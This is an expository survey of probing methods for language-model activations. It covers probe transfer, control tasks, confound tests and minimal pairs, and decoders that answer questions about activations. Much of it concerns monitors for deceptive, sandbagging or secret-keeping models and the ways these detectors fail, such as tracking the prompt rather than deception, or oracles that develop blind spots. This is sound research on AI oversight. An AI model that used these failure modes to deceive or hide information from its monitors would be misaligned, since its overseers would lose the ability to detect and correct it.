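Suppose a researcher has eleven linear probes on a vector of 3,584 entries. Moving the activation perpendicular to all eleven weight vectors changes no score. The quotient treats activations that differ only in this way as the same, so eleven numbers are enough to describe each activation in it. In practice, she stacks the weight vectors in a matrix and keeps the directions whose singular values aren't close to zero. Near-duplicate probes add very little to these directions. If the 55 harm probes are almost parallel, their quotient has little more than one useful dimension.

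Lee and Kondor prove that if the probes of two models compute the same set of scores, the two quotients differ only by a linear change of coordinates, whatever the rest of the activations look like. To transfer probes between real models, they run both models on the same unlabelled texts and use ridge regression to map the second model's activations to the first model's quotient. They can then apply the original probes to the second model without any labels for it.

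They trained eleven probes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, five for broad safety-related properties and six for narrower kinds of harm. The table gives the AUROC for the broad ones, first in the original model and then after transfer:

| Target | Original | Qwen-3B | Qwen-14B | Qwen-Coder | Mistral-7B | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
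| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.926 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.857 | 0.867 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The random network has the usual structure but untrained weights. Four of its five scores are close to chance, so the alignment step alone can't explain the transfer. The exception is harmful content, at 0.632. Even an untrained network passes on some information about which words a text contains, and that may be enough to pick out some harmful texts. The clearest failure to transfer is jailbreaking, where the probe scored 0.974 in the original model and 0.669 in Mistral.

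The quotient doesn't make the transferred probes more accurate. For toxicity and sentiment, aligning the full activations gave the same results. This is expected because ridge regression with a fixed penalty gains nothing from fitting several outputs together. In effect, the method trains a new probe on the second model, using the old probe's scores as labels.

The quotient can warn researchers about properties that the probe set doesn't cover. Lee and Kondor left out three properties and measured how much of each one's probe direction lay within the quotient. For privacy violations, the share was 0.014. Transferring that probe to Qwen-3B through the quotient gave an AUROC of 0.681, while aligning the full activations gave 0.952. Lee and Kondor count such cases as silent failures of full alignment because the probe set provided no evidence that the transfer would work, but the transferred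 privacy probe did work. Five of 21 properties fell into this category with the full set of eleven probes, and eight did with only the five broad probes, so a researcher who trusted the warning would have discarded these working probes.

The warning may also be too strict because it uses plain geometry. A direction can lie almost entirely outside the quotient and still produce scores that correlate with those of the probes in the set. That would explain why the privacy probe did better than chance through a quotient that contained little of its direction.

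### Whether sharing saves labels

Lee and Kondor found that toxicity and sentiment probes transferred to a new model without new labels matched or beat probes trained from scratch on 500 labels for that model. However, these labels describe the text and don't depend on the model, so anyone who still has the original labelled texts can run the new model on them and train a fresh probe without labelling anything. Transfer saves labelling work when those texts are no longer available, or when the label depends on what a particular model did, such as whether it lied.

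It also reuses labels for the same target, whereas in theory labels for one target can help with another. In the earlier example, pooling labels across ten targets with a common direction and independent label noise was equivalent to having ten times as much data for each. This would help most with rare properties like concealment, for which Zhang and colleagues had to write synthetic examples.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, give a reason to expect less benefit from sharing. They trained single probes with very few positive examples to detect spam in Gemma-2-9b and dishonest answers in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. With one to ten positives, adding many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) raised the AUROC of the five best probe designs by about 0.05 on average, compared with using equal numbers of positives and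 negatives. With 50 to 150 positives, the extra negatives made almost no difference.

Normal behaviour is usually plentiful, so negative examples are easy to collect. They probably help by covering the variation in ordinary activations, which keeps the probe from relying on accidental features of a few positives. A related target could still add information about where the positives lie, which negatives can't provide. In the spam experiment, doubling the positives with machine-written spam raised the AUROC by 0.026 and the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 10 percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim put this at roughly the effect of doubling the real examples. If a second target acted like a doubling of the positives, its benefit might be roughly similar.

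"Reliable" may be too strong a word for these results. Spam is an easy concept for current models, and the tests included only examples that the model itself could classify correctly. When the researchers applied the email spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. Probes for rare and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour could well need more positive examples, and sharing might matter more for them.

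### Direct comparisons of shared and separate probes

Two studies come close to a direct comparison, and they disagree somewhat. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* trained probes on seven question sets, from trivia to biology and maths, to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. A single probe trained on all seven sets did slightly worse than separate probes for each. A probe trained on six sets did much worse on the seventh than that set's own probe, as did the best combination of the six other sets' probes. This means that each set needs some direction of its own.

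The paper also reports that adding the seven separate weight vectors worked about as well as joint training. It takes this as evidence that the vectors are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping vectors would interfere, but overlapping vectors don't always interfere. Seven identical vectors, for example, would add up to a multiple of the same vector.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, by contrast, the joint probe matched the best separate ones. The labels may explain the difference. Most of that paper's data are plainly true or false statements or deliberate lies, while a wrong answer to a trivia question is often an unintentional error that the model cannot detect. The signs of a likely mistake may well also differ between recalling a fact and doing arithmetic.

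Both comparisons concern one property in several settings, and both use exactly the same weights in every setting. A low-rank probe is more flexible because each target can combine the shared directions in its own way. Both studies also had plenty of labels, whereas the theory predicts a gain mainly when labels are few. Neither result therefore shows whether sharing would help with, say, ten kinds of harm and twenty labelled examples of each. Nobody appears to have tested this on a language model by fitting separate ridge probes and reduced-rank probes to the same activations and scoring every target. The test data would need to contain each kind of harm without the others, because otherwise a shared probe could do well by detecting harm in general.

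## Tests for targets that only appear to be predicted

Tests with random labels can show whether a probe's score comes from memorisation or luck. Detecting a confound requires data in which the confound and the target do not vary together.

### Control tasks and selectivity

For some words, a probe can predict the part of speech from the word alone. "Walked" is almost always a verb, so a probe that recognises the word can tag it correctly even if the activations contain no information about grammar. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can do this. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags and used the same tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training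 sentences, so memorisation works on held-out data too.

They call this a control task and define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives percentages for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
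| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points of accuracy on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones, so its 97.3% on the real tags is much weaker evidence about grammar. Making either probe smaller reduces memorisation with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which switches off random inputs during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, didn't reliably reduce it.

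Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was 0.6 points lower than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which would help the probe on both the real task and the control task.

A control accuracy of 71.2% doesn't mean that 71 of the 97 points on the real task came from memorisation, since the probe may use different information for each task. The method also requires inputs that recur, such as words. If the target is the truth of a whole reply and every reply occurs once, no probe can predict random labels on held-out replies. The researcher could instead give each prompt a random label and test the probe on new replies to the same prompts. If the probe predicts those labels, it can recognise prompts, so she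 should keep all replies to the same prompt together, in either the training data or the test data.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the real labels among the examples, refits the probe and records its score. If k of N shuffles do at least as well as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). With 5,000 shuffles, the smallest possible value is 1/5,001, just under 0.0002. The reasoning probes in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* reached that limit, so their accuracy was very unlikely to be luck. But shuffling breaks the labels' link to a confound as well as to the target, so a probe that reads a confound easily passes the test.

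The shuffling has to keep groups in the data together. For example, if a dataset has ten replies to each of fifty scenarios and the label depends on the scenario, the researcher should shuffle labels between scenarios, because shuffling them between individual replies makes the comparison scores too close to chance.

Even a correct shuffle test can be easy to pass. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to a model's activations while it judged a response, to predict whether the response was deceptive. With shuffled labels, the 95th percentile of the AUROC was about 0.54. For 100 random directions, scored without any fitting, it was between 0.75 and 0.87. Presumably the activations varied mostly along a few directions, some of which correlated with the label, so many random directions correlated with it too. A fitted probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would have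 beaten the shuffled labels without being better than a lucky random direction. The actual probes scored between 0.90 and 0.98.

Another comparison trains the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probe can still score above chance, as with Lee and Kondor's harmful-content probe. If it scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, the score isn't evidence of anything the model learned, though the probe may still work as an alarm. Hewitt and Liang cite Zhang and Bowman (2018), who found that trained and random networks were easier to tell apart when the probe had a small training set.

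### Many targets and many layers

Suppose a researcher tests 20 targets that the activations don't encode, each at 40 layers, and calls a result significant when p is below 0.05. She runs 800 tests and should expect 40 false positives. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the false positives tend to occur in consecutive layers, which can look like a property emerging in the middle of the network.

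Reporting only the best layer makes this worse. If the layers were independent, each target would have an 87% chance of a significant result in at least one layer. With 100 positive and 100 negative test examples, the best of 40 such probes would have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average, and the best of all 800 about 0.63.

There are several remedies:

- **Bonferroni's correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/800 = 0.0000625. A permutation test needs at least 15,999 shuffles to reach such a value.
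- **The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure** limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05k/800, and reports those k results.
- **Shuffling the whole search** means refitting at every layer after each shuffle and keeping the best score. The real best score then has to beat these best scores. This takes the similarity of neighbouring layers into account.
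- **Nested selection** chooses the layer using only the training part of each split and scores it on the rest. With one test per target, 20 null targets give about one false positive.

Asad and colleagues used nested selection and a shuffled-label test that accounted for selection. They also kept all responses to a scenario in the same part of the data.

Which layer is best can also depend largely on chance. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used resampling to estimate the best layer for four sizes of Gemma 3. For the largest, with 27 billion parameters and 62 layers, the 95% interval ran from layer 9 to layer 61.

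### Examples on which label and confound disagree

Suppose the target and a confound are each present in half of the examples and agree in 90% of them. A probe that detects only the confound is 90% accurate, both on training data and on held-out data from the same source. On data where the two are independent, it is 50% accurate.

The original test set may be enough to show whether a probe predicts the target or a confound. Suppose the target and the confound disagree on 100 of 1,000 test examples. A probe that perfectly tracks the confound gets those 100 wrong and the other 900 right. A probe that tracks the target but makes random errors 10% of the time gets about 90 of the 100 right. Both probes are about 90% accurate overall, so accuracy on the 100 disagreements should be reported separately.

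In Kumar's data, half of the system prompts told the model to lie, and each example was labelled according to the prompt the model received. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly anyway. At 4 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 when the model had verifiably lied and 0.999 when it had not. At 27 billion, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998. The probe therefore didn't depend on whether the answer was false. Kumar points out that it may detect an intention to deceive, which would be useful, or merely the presence of the instruction to lie.

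### Regressing out a confound

Regression can remove a known confound from the activations before the probe sees them. The researcher puts the activations in a table H and the confounds in a table F, with one row per example in each. She predicts every activation entry from the confounds by ridge regression and keeps the remainder:

R = H − F(FᵀF + λI)⁻¹FᵀH

A probe fitted to R can't use any linear function of the confounds, apart from a small trace left by the penalty λ. But the regression can also remove part of the target. Suppose an activation entry equals the label t (+1 or −1) plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe on this entry is right 98% of the time. A confound c agrees with t in 90% of examples, but the entry doesn't encode c. Because t and c have a correlation of 0.8, the regression subtracts 0.8c from the entry anyway. That leaves 0.2t where t and c agree and 1.8t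 where they disagree, and the probe's accuracy falls to 69%.

If the entry had encoded only the confound, accuracy would have fallen to 50%, so accuracy that stays above 50% after the regression is evidence that the probe is using something other than a linear trace of the confound. A fall in accuracy doesn't show that the probe was using the confound, because when t and c always agree, accuracy falls to 50% whether the probe was using t or c.

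*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* describes this last situation. The model was Qwen3-14B, and the data were 250 deductive, 250 inductive and 250 abductive questions. The confounds were the question's source benchmark, its number of answer options, and the length of the response. After the regression, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, so the paper attributes the whole result to format.

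However, each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the source and the label are the same variable. Regressing out the source subtracts the average activation of each class. When all classes have the same average, the best logistic probe has weights of zero, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. The regression shows that these data can't separate reasoning from format, which is reason enough to distrust the 100% accuracy, but it doesn't show which of the two the probe used.

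In another of the paper's tests, the probe remained nearly perfect when only questions with four options were included, so the number of options wasn't its only cue. The researchers also tried to change the model's reasoning by moving its activations from one class average towards another, but 5 of 20 random directions worked at least as well. This result is more about what information the model uses than what its activations encode.

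Response length can be a consequence of the target. If a model refuses harmful requests in one sentence, regressing out length removes part of what distinguishes them from harmless ones. Collecting deductive and inductive questions in the same format is safer, as is using control datasets in which the confound never varies.

### Probes trained without the concept

Often nobody has listed the confounds. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, devised a test that doesn't need a list. They used ResNet50, an image-recognition network, and 148 kinds of object, such as horses:

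1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on further images without horses, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as containing one.
3. Train a second probe to distinguish these false positives from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on new images, half of which contain horses.

No horses appeared in the second probe's training images. Even so, these false-positive probes had an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine between the two weight vectors was 0.62, while probes for sinks and toilets, which occur in similar rooms, had a cosine of 0.44.

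Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a large part of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, which they define as features that predict the object but aren't necessary for it. Some similarity between the two probes is built into the procedure, though, because the first determines the second's training examples. A cow mistaken for a horse also resembles a horse in its legs and general shape, which few people would call a confound. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without training on any examples of the target, so an accuracy of 81% is weak evidence that a probe has learned the target.

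The same procedure would work for a harm probe. A researcher could collect harmless replies that the probe flags, train a second probe on them, and test it on harmful replies. Reading the flagged replies might also reveal the confound, for example if most of them mention weapons in a historical context.

### Labels that follow the prompt

Deception is particularly prone to confounds because researchers usually have to provoke it. For example, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) pairs each factual statement with an honest and a dishonest system prompt, and trains the probe to predict which prompt preceded the statement. It leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is given "The blue whale is the" without the word that makes the statement true or false. This keeps literal truth out of the activations, but the prompt still completely determines the label.

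In Asad and colleagues' study, the overlap between prompt and label was greatest in the test with the highest scores. They had Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B read responses that the same models had written earlier under four prompts, two of which asked for an ordinary answer and two for a false one. A separate language model judged which responses were deceptive. The researchers fitted probes on two benchmarks and tested them on a third, ThoughtCrime, where the AUROC was between 0.99 and 1.00.

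On ThoughtCrime, however, the ordinary prompts almost never led to deceptive responses, and the other two usually did. Based on the published rates, a probe that only recognised responses to the prompts asking for a false answer would have an AUROC of about 0.998 for GPT-OSS and 0.92 for Qwen, if each prompt contributed equally many responses. Asad and colleagues warn about this and recommend quoting the cross-validated scores from the other two benchmarks. On those benchmarks, the models were sometimes deceptive under ordinary prompts too, and the same calculation gives only 0.70 to 0.84. The probes scored 0.90 to 0.98, which suggests that they detected more than the prompt.

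The researchers then checked whether the same directions were active while the models wrote the responses, by comparing pairs of responses to the same scenario. In some pairs, only one response was deceptive. In others, both responses had the same label but came from different prompts, so any difference in score had to come from the prompt. For GPT-OSS, two of the probes separated the first kind of pair with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.68, and the second kind with AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.67. Changing the prompt therefore moved the score as much as deception did. Many random directions did at least as well as these probes.

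### Text-only baselines and changes of style

A text-only baseline predicts the label from the words of the reply, without any activations. If it does as well as the probe, the data are too easy to show anything about the model. Kumar used a logistic regression on word frequencies that gives rare words more weight. He also tested whether his probes still worked when the model wrote in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive replies in each. The table gives AUROC by model size:

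| Parameters | Probe, neutral style | Words only, neutral style | Probe, average of eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.56 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 0.999 | 0.49 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 1.000 | 0.48 | 0.485 |

The probes easily passed the first test but failed the second, so a text baseline's poor performance doesn't guarantee that a probe is robust. One reason is that the baseline evidently used only the replies, since the system prompts would have revealed the label. The activations at the end of a reply can still contain information about the system prompt, and a baseline without the prompt can't rule out that the probes relied on this information.

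Kumar then added replies in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. At 27 billion parameters, the new probe's average AUROC on the four test styles was 0.983, compared with 0.485 for the old probe. Most of this increase came from moving the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained only on neutral replies already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. The varied training data added the other 0.062. At 4 billion parameters, it raised the score from 0.916 to 0.979.

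Varying the styles doesn't separate deception from the instruction to deceive, because every deceptive example had a prompt that asked for deception. Kumar thinks the improved probe more likely learned a more robust sign of the prompt.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two examples with opposite labels that differ only in the words that decide the label. Features the two share, such as topic, format and source, are equally common under both labels, so they can't predict the label. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) built six datasets of minimal pairs with up to a million labels each. They found that in many public safety datasets the label can be predicted from the words alone, and that probes on several of those public datasets were close to their best score after only 32 labels.

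One of Wu and Wei's true statements is that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army. The false version replaces the Army with the Marine Corps, which is the right answer for someone else, so the answer doesn't sound false on its own. For policy violations, both examples in a pair contain the same text but different rules, and the text breaks only one of the rules. For harmful requests, a language model wrote a harmless version that keeps as many of the words as possible. If a word kept appearing on one side of the pairs, they had later pairs use it on the other.

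Probes need far more labels on such data. For truth, Wu and Wei used a linear probe that reads every layer at every token, and fitted its error, 1 − AUROC, on seven Qwen2.5 models:

E = E₀ + (0.5 − E₀) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), with E₀ = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

N is the number of parameters in billions and D is the number of labels. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.68 with 1,000 labels and 0.90 with 100,000. With a million labels, the measured AUROC rose from 0.82 for the smallest model to 0.944 for the largest, which has 72 billion parameters. The formula's predictions differ from individual measurements by 0.03 on average. The lack of shortcuts is only one reason for the slow progress, since a small model may not know where Bruce Darnell served.

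Minimal pairs within each target don't separate one target from another. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy data, the user makes one of the claims from the truth data and the assistant always agrees. The label records whether the claim is false, so a probe for falsehood would score just as well as a probe for sycophancy. The jailbreak and prompt-injection data reuse the harmful requests and their harmless twins, so the label in all three datasets is whether the request is harmful. Separating sycophancy from falsehood would take more examples, such as ones where the assistant disagrees with a false claim or agrees with a false claim that the user didn't make.

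### Choosing or removing directions

A researcher who can't collect better data can restrict the directions the probe may use. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the probes on a model that reports on its insider trading, on one that is asked to confirm what it did, and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). They described the activations by their top 100 principal components and looked for components that would carry over to these test cases.

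To find out what was possible, they added components one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the score on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data. This search needed just 8 to 15 components. To select components without those labels, they asked a language model to describe each component from the 16 role-play examples with its highest and lowest values, and to rate how likely it was to generalise. They kept the 19 components with the top rating in two runs:

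| Test data | All activations | Chosen by descriptions | Chosen with labels from the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions closed 78% of the gap for insider trading reports but only 25% for sandbagging, which differs most from role-play. On the third test set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little to gain. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily didn't help. These results come from one model and one training set, so they are a promising start at most, but they suggest that a probe can fail on new data even when its training data contained a better direction.

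Another approach is to fit a probe for the confound and project its direction out of the activations. But if the target and confound are correlated, the probe also uses information about the target, so the projection removes some of that information too. Suppose one activation entry is the target plus noise and another is the confound plus noise. The target, the confound and both noise terms have variance 1, and the target and confound correlate at 0.8. The best least-squares probe for the confound has a weight of 0.40 on the confound's entry and 0.24 on the target's entry. Projecting out its direction leaves an activation that correlates with the target at 0.40, compared with 0.71 for the target's entry alone.

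*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by fitting both probes at once and requiring their weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the example, each probe in the best perpendicular pair uses only its own entry, so removing the confound leaves the 0.71 intact. In real activations, each property may occupy several directions. The algorithm therefore repeatedly projects out the target's direction and refits both probes until a statistical test no longer detects the target. It then records the current confound direction, removes it from the original activations, and starts again to find the next one.

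The paper reports that this method outperformed earlier removal methods on the bird, celebrity and sentence-pair benchmarks later used for whitening. Unlike choosing components, the method needs labels for the confound. It also assumes that the two properties lie in perpendicular directions, which isn't true in the earlier two-coin example. Holstege and colleagues argue that a space with many dimensions should usually contain perpendicular directions that predict both properties well enough.

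### Scoring every probe on every target

With several targets, the researcher can look for confounds among the targets themselves by scoring every probe on every target. The result is a grid with one row per probe and one column per target. Kumar made such a grid for three datasets: false answers on instruction, deceptive role-play, and answers that contradict the model's own belief. These are the AUROCs for the model with 27 billion parameters:

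| Probe trained on | False answers | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The diagonal is perfect and on its own would suggest three excellent deception probes. Off the diagonal, only the transfer from role-play to false answers is clearly above chance, which shows that transfer can work in one direction only. The 0.147 is far below chance, so something that goes with deception in the first dataset evidently goes with honesty in the third.

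Each column in Kumar's grid has its own examples. When all targets are labels on the same replies, correlations between the labels also affect the cells off the diagonal. Suppose a probe for target A has an AUROC of α on A, and its scores don't depend on target B among replies with the same A label. Its AUROC on B is then

0.5 + d · (α − 0.5)

where d is the share of replies with A among those with B, minus the share with A among those without B. If half of the replies are harmful, half are short, and the two labels agree in 90% of cases, d is 0.8. A harm probe with an AUROC of 0.95 should then score 0.86 on shortness without reading length at all. If it scores 0.93, it probably does read length to some extent. If it scores 0.70, its scores vary with length in the opposite direction once harmfulness is held fixed.

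A more direct check is to compute the AUROC for shortness separately among harmful and harmless replies, where it should be 0.5. With 1,000 replies, 450 of the harmful ones are short and 50 are long, so the estimate for harmful replies has a margin of error of about 0.08. For numerical targets, partial correlations like those of Takagi and colleagues serve the same purpose.

When two labels always agree or always disagree, no cell can separate them. In Jayabahu's game, the true bit and the prescribed answer are opposites on every rival trial, so d is −1 and a probe's two AUROCs must add up to 1. His score of 0.006 for truth is the same measurement as a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer, so a grid that lists both contains only one finding.

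On test data where the targets are independent, every off-diagonal cell should be close to 0.5, and exceptions are easier to interpret. If the harm probe predicts length but the length probe doesn't predict harm, length is probably a confound in the harm probe. If the threat and insult probes each predict the other's target, both may be detecting harm in general. But a grid for 20 targets has 380 off-diagonal cells, and about 19 of them will be significant at the 5% level by chance.

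If the researcher wants to compare grids for different prompts or versions of a model, she should also fit each probe only once. Jayabahu tested truth probes under 14 system prompts on the same Llama model. When he refitted the probe for each prompt, using only ally trials, its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he fitted a single probe under another prompt and left it unchanged, the range was 0.875 to 1.000. The refitted scores alone would have suggested that some prompts reversed how the model encodes truth.

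## Language models trained to answer many questions about activations

In a question-answering system like LatentQA, one language model, the decoder, answers questions about the activations of another, the subject model. A probe must be trained on new labels for each new property, while the decoder needs only a new question. However, the decoder's answer may come from somewhere other than the activations.

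### How activations enter the decoder

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a subject model's activations encode that a film review is positive. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe a format for this. She runs the subject model on the review, saves the layer-18 activations of three tokens, and gives the decoder this prompt:

Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?

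The review itself isn't in the prompt. The three separate question marks are placeholders. The decoder processes the prompt normally through its second layer, which produces an activation h at each placeholder. The program then adds the saved activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h has length 50 and v has length 2,000, the program adds v/40, so the decoder receives the direction of v but not its length. This scaling keeps a vector with massive activations from overwhelming the others, although a few coordinates still determine its direction almost entirely. The later layers process h′, and the decoder predicts the next token, which should be "Yes" or "No".

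The decoder starts as a copy of the subject model. Training leaves the original weights alone and adjusts a small low-rank addition to each weight matrix, known as a LoRA adapter. The loss is the usual one for predicting text, summed over the tokens of the correct answer:

loss = −Σ log p(answer token | activations, question, earlier answer tokens)

The loss is 0.22 if the decoder gives the correct answer "Yes" a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if the probability is 0.1. For yes/no questions, the difference between the decoder's scores for "Yes" and "No" can serve as a probe score, so AUROC applies to decoders too.

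*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) introduced the task of answering questions about a model's activations and trained a language model to do it. Barez and colleagues explain that a proprietary language model wrote prompts that give the subject model some property, along with questions and answers about that property. A prompt might tell the subject model to talk like a pirate. An earlier method, Patchscopes, inserted activations into a language model without training it to interpret them.

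### A mixture of training tasks

Karvonen and colleagues call their decoders activation oracles. They trained them on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? |
| Seven yes/no classification tasks | 336,000 | Is this statement true? |
| Predicting nearby text | 600,000 | Which tokens came before or after this? |

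The system-prompt questions come from LatentQA. Predicting nearby text needs no labels, because the text already contains the answers, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

The researchers trained oracles for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5, adding the tasks in stages. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, and was within error of the best in the other two.

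Adding tasks also added examples, so a further comparison on Qwen3-8B kept the total at 400,000. Using 60% of those examples for text prediction improved most scores, even though it left fewer labelled questions. Training on one task can therefore help a decoder with others. Training on the full million examples gave the best results overall.

### Tests on information missing from the text

The main tests used subject models that concealed information. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Other models concealed an assumption about the user's gender or an encoded instruction. In a fourth test, an auditing agent had to work out what a model's fine-tuning was about from the oracle's description of how the fine-tuning had changed the model's activations. The oracles had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model.

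On Taboo, the oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On the encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On the fine-tuning test, the oracle and an existing method both scored about 2 out of 5. The oracle matched or beat every earlier method based on internals on all four tests, and it matched or beat the best method of any kind, including clever prompting, on three.

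A decoder trained only on the system-prompt questions was within the standard error of the best earlier internal methods on all three secret-keeping tests. Its Taboo accuracy rose from 4.4% to 21.6% when it received the activation at the start of the reply instead of the whole sequence. The full oracle also did noticeably better on this test with one activation, so accuracy depended heavily on the choice of tokens, which an auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tune.

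The oracles also generalised to seven yes/no tasks outside their training data, such as identifying a text's language or a headline's topic. They did better on these tasks than untrained models and the narrowly trained decoders. Karvonen and colleagues don't compare the oracles with linear probes here.

### Oracles that miss a secret they trained on

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a particular fine-tuned model was especially bad at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, using the same training questions for each, and asked every oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?"

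The table shows the percentage of cases in which the oracles named the secret word, for models trained only to give helpful hints. "Original" is an oracle trained on the unmodified Qwen3-8B. "Other word" is the average for oracles trained on models with a different secret word, and "same word" is the oracle trained on a model with the same secret word. In the last three columns, the subject model's reply was a fixed neutral text such as "I understand."

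| Secret | Hint: original | Hint: other word | Hint: same word | Fixed: original | Fixed: other word | Fixed: same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 94 | 78 | 45 | 98 | 13 | 1 |
| Flag | 96 | 83 | 47 | 63 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaf | 90 | 49 | 14 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Moon | 94 | 82 | 46 | 85 | 5 | 1 |
| Wave | 95 | 61 | 22 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

When the subject model gave hints, each specialised oracle did badly on its own word, and the results were worst for "leaf" and "wave". The original oracle named the same words at least 90% of the time, so the activations contained the information.

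An oracle that recovers a hint such as "it grows on trees" from the activations can use it to guess "leaf", but the fixed replies are neutral and contain no such clues. With these replies, the original oracle still named the secret word in 68% of cases on average, while the specialised oracles almost never did, whatever the word. In addition to having a blind spot for one word, the specialised oracles had apparently lost most of their ability to detect a secret without clues.

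The blind spot was much smaller when half of the subject model's fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. The same-word oracles then averaged 66% on hints, compared with 78% for the original. When the subject models were trained to refuse direct requests for the secret, the same-word and other-word oracles were about equally accurate.

### What the linear probes showed

Bersia and Gaintseva also trained linear probes on the subject models' activations to identify the secret word. Accuracy was at least 98% at every layer and with every kind of prompt, including unrelated arithmetic questions. But they acknowledge that the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could succeed by recognising the model instead of the word. Probes that transferred between separately fine-tuned models with the same secret are better evidence that the activations encode the word.

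When the subject gave hints, probes on the specialised oracles' own late activations identified the secret about 93% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. This was nearly as often as probes on the original oracle's activations did. These probes may also have recognised the subject model. With only five options, a probe that detects four of the words can find the fifth by elimination, so high accuracy doesn't prove that the oracle's activations encode its own word.

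Editing the oracles gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the trained additions from layers 18 to 23, the probability of an oracle's own word rose by a factor of 1.5 to 3. For "leaf", it rose from 0.14 to 0.29. Information about the word must therefore have reached these layers, and the additions there made the oracle less likely to name it. Each figure comes from only 20 examples.

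A likely explanation is that the leaf model's activations contain a trace of "leaf" whatever text the model processes, while the oracle's training questions are never about the secret. Since the trace doesn't help answer them, the oracle may learn during training to ignore it.

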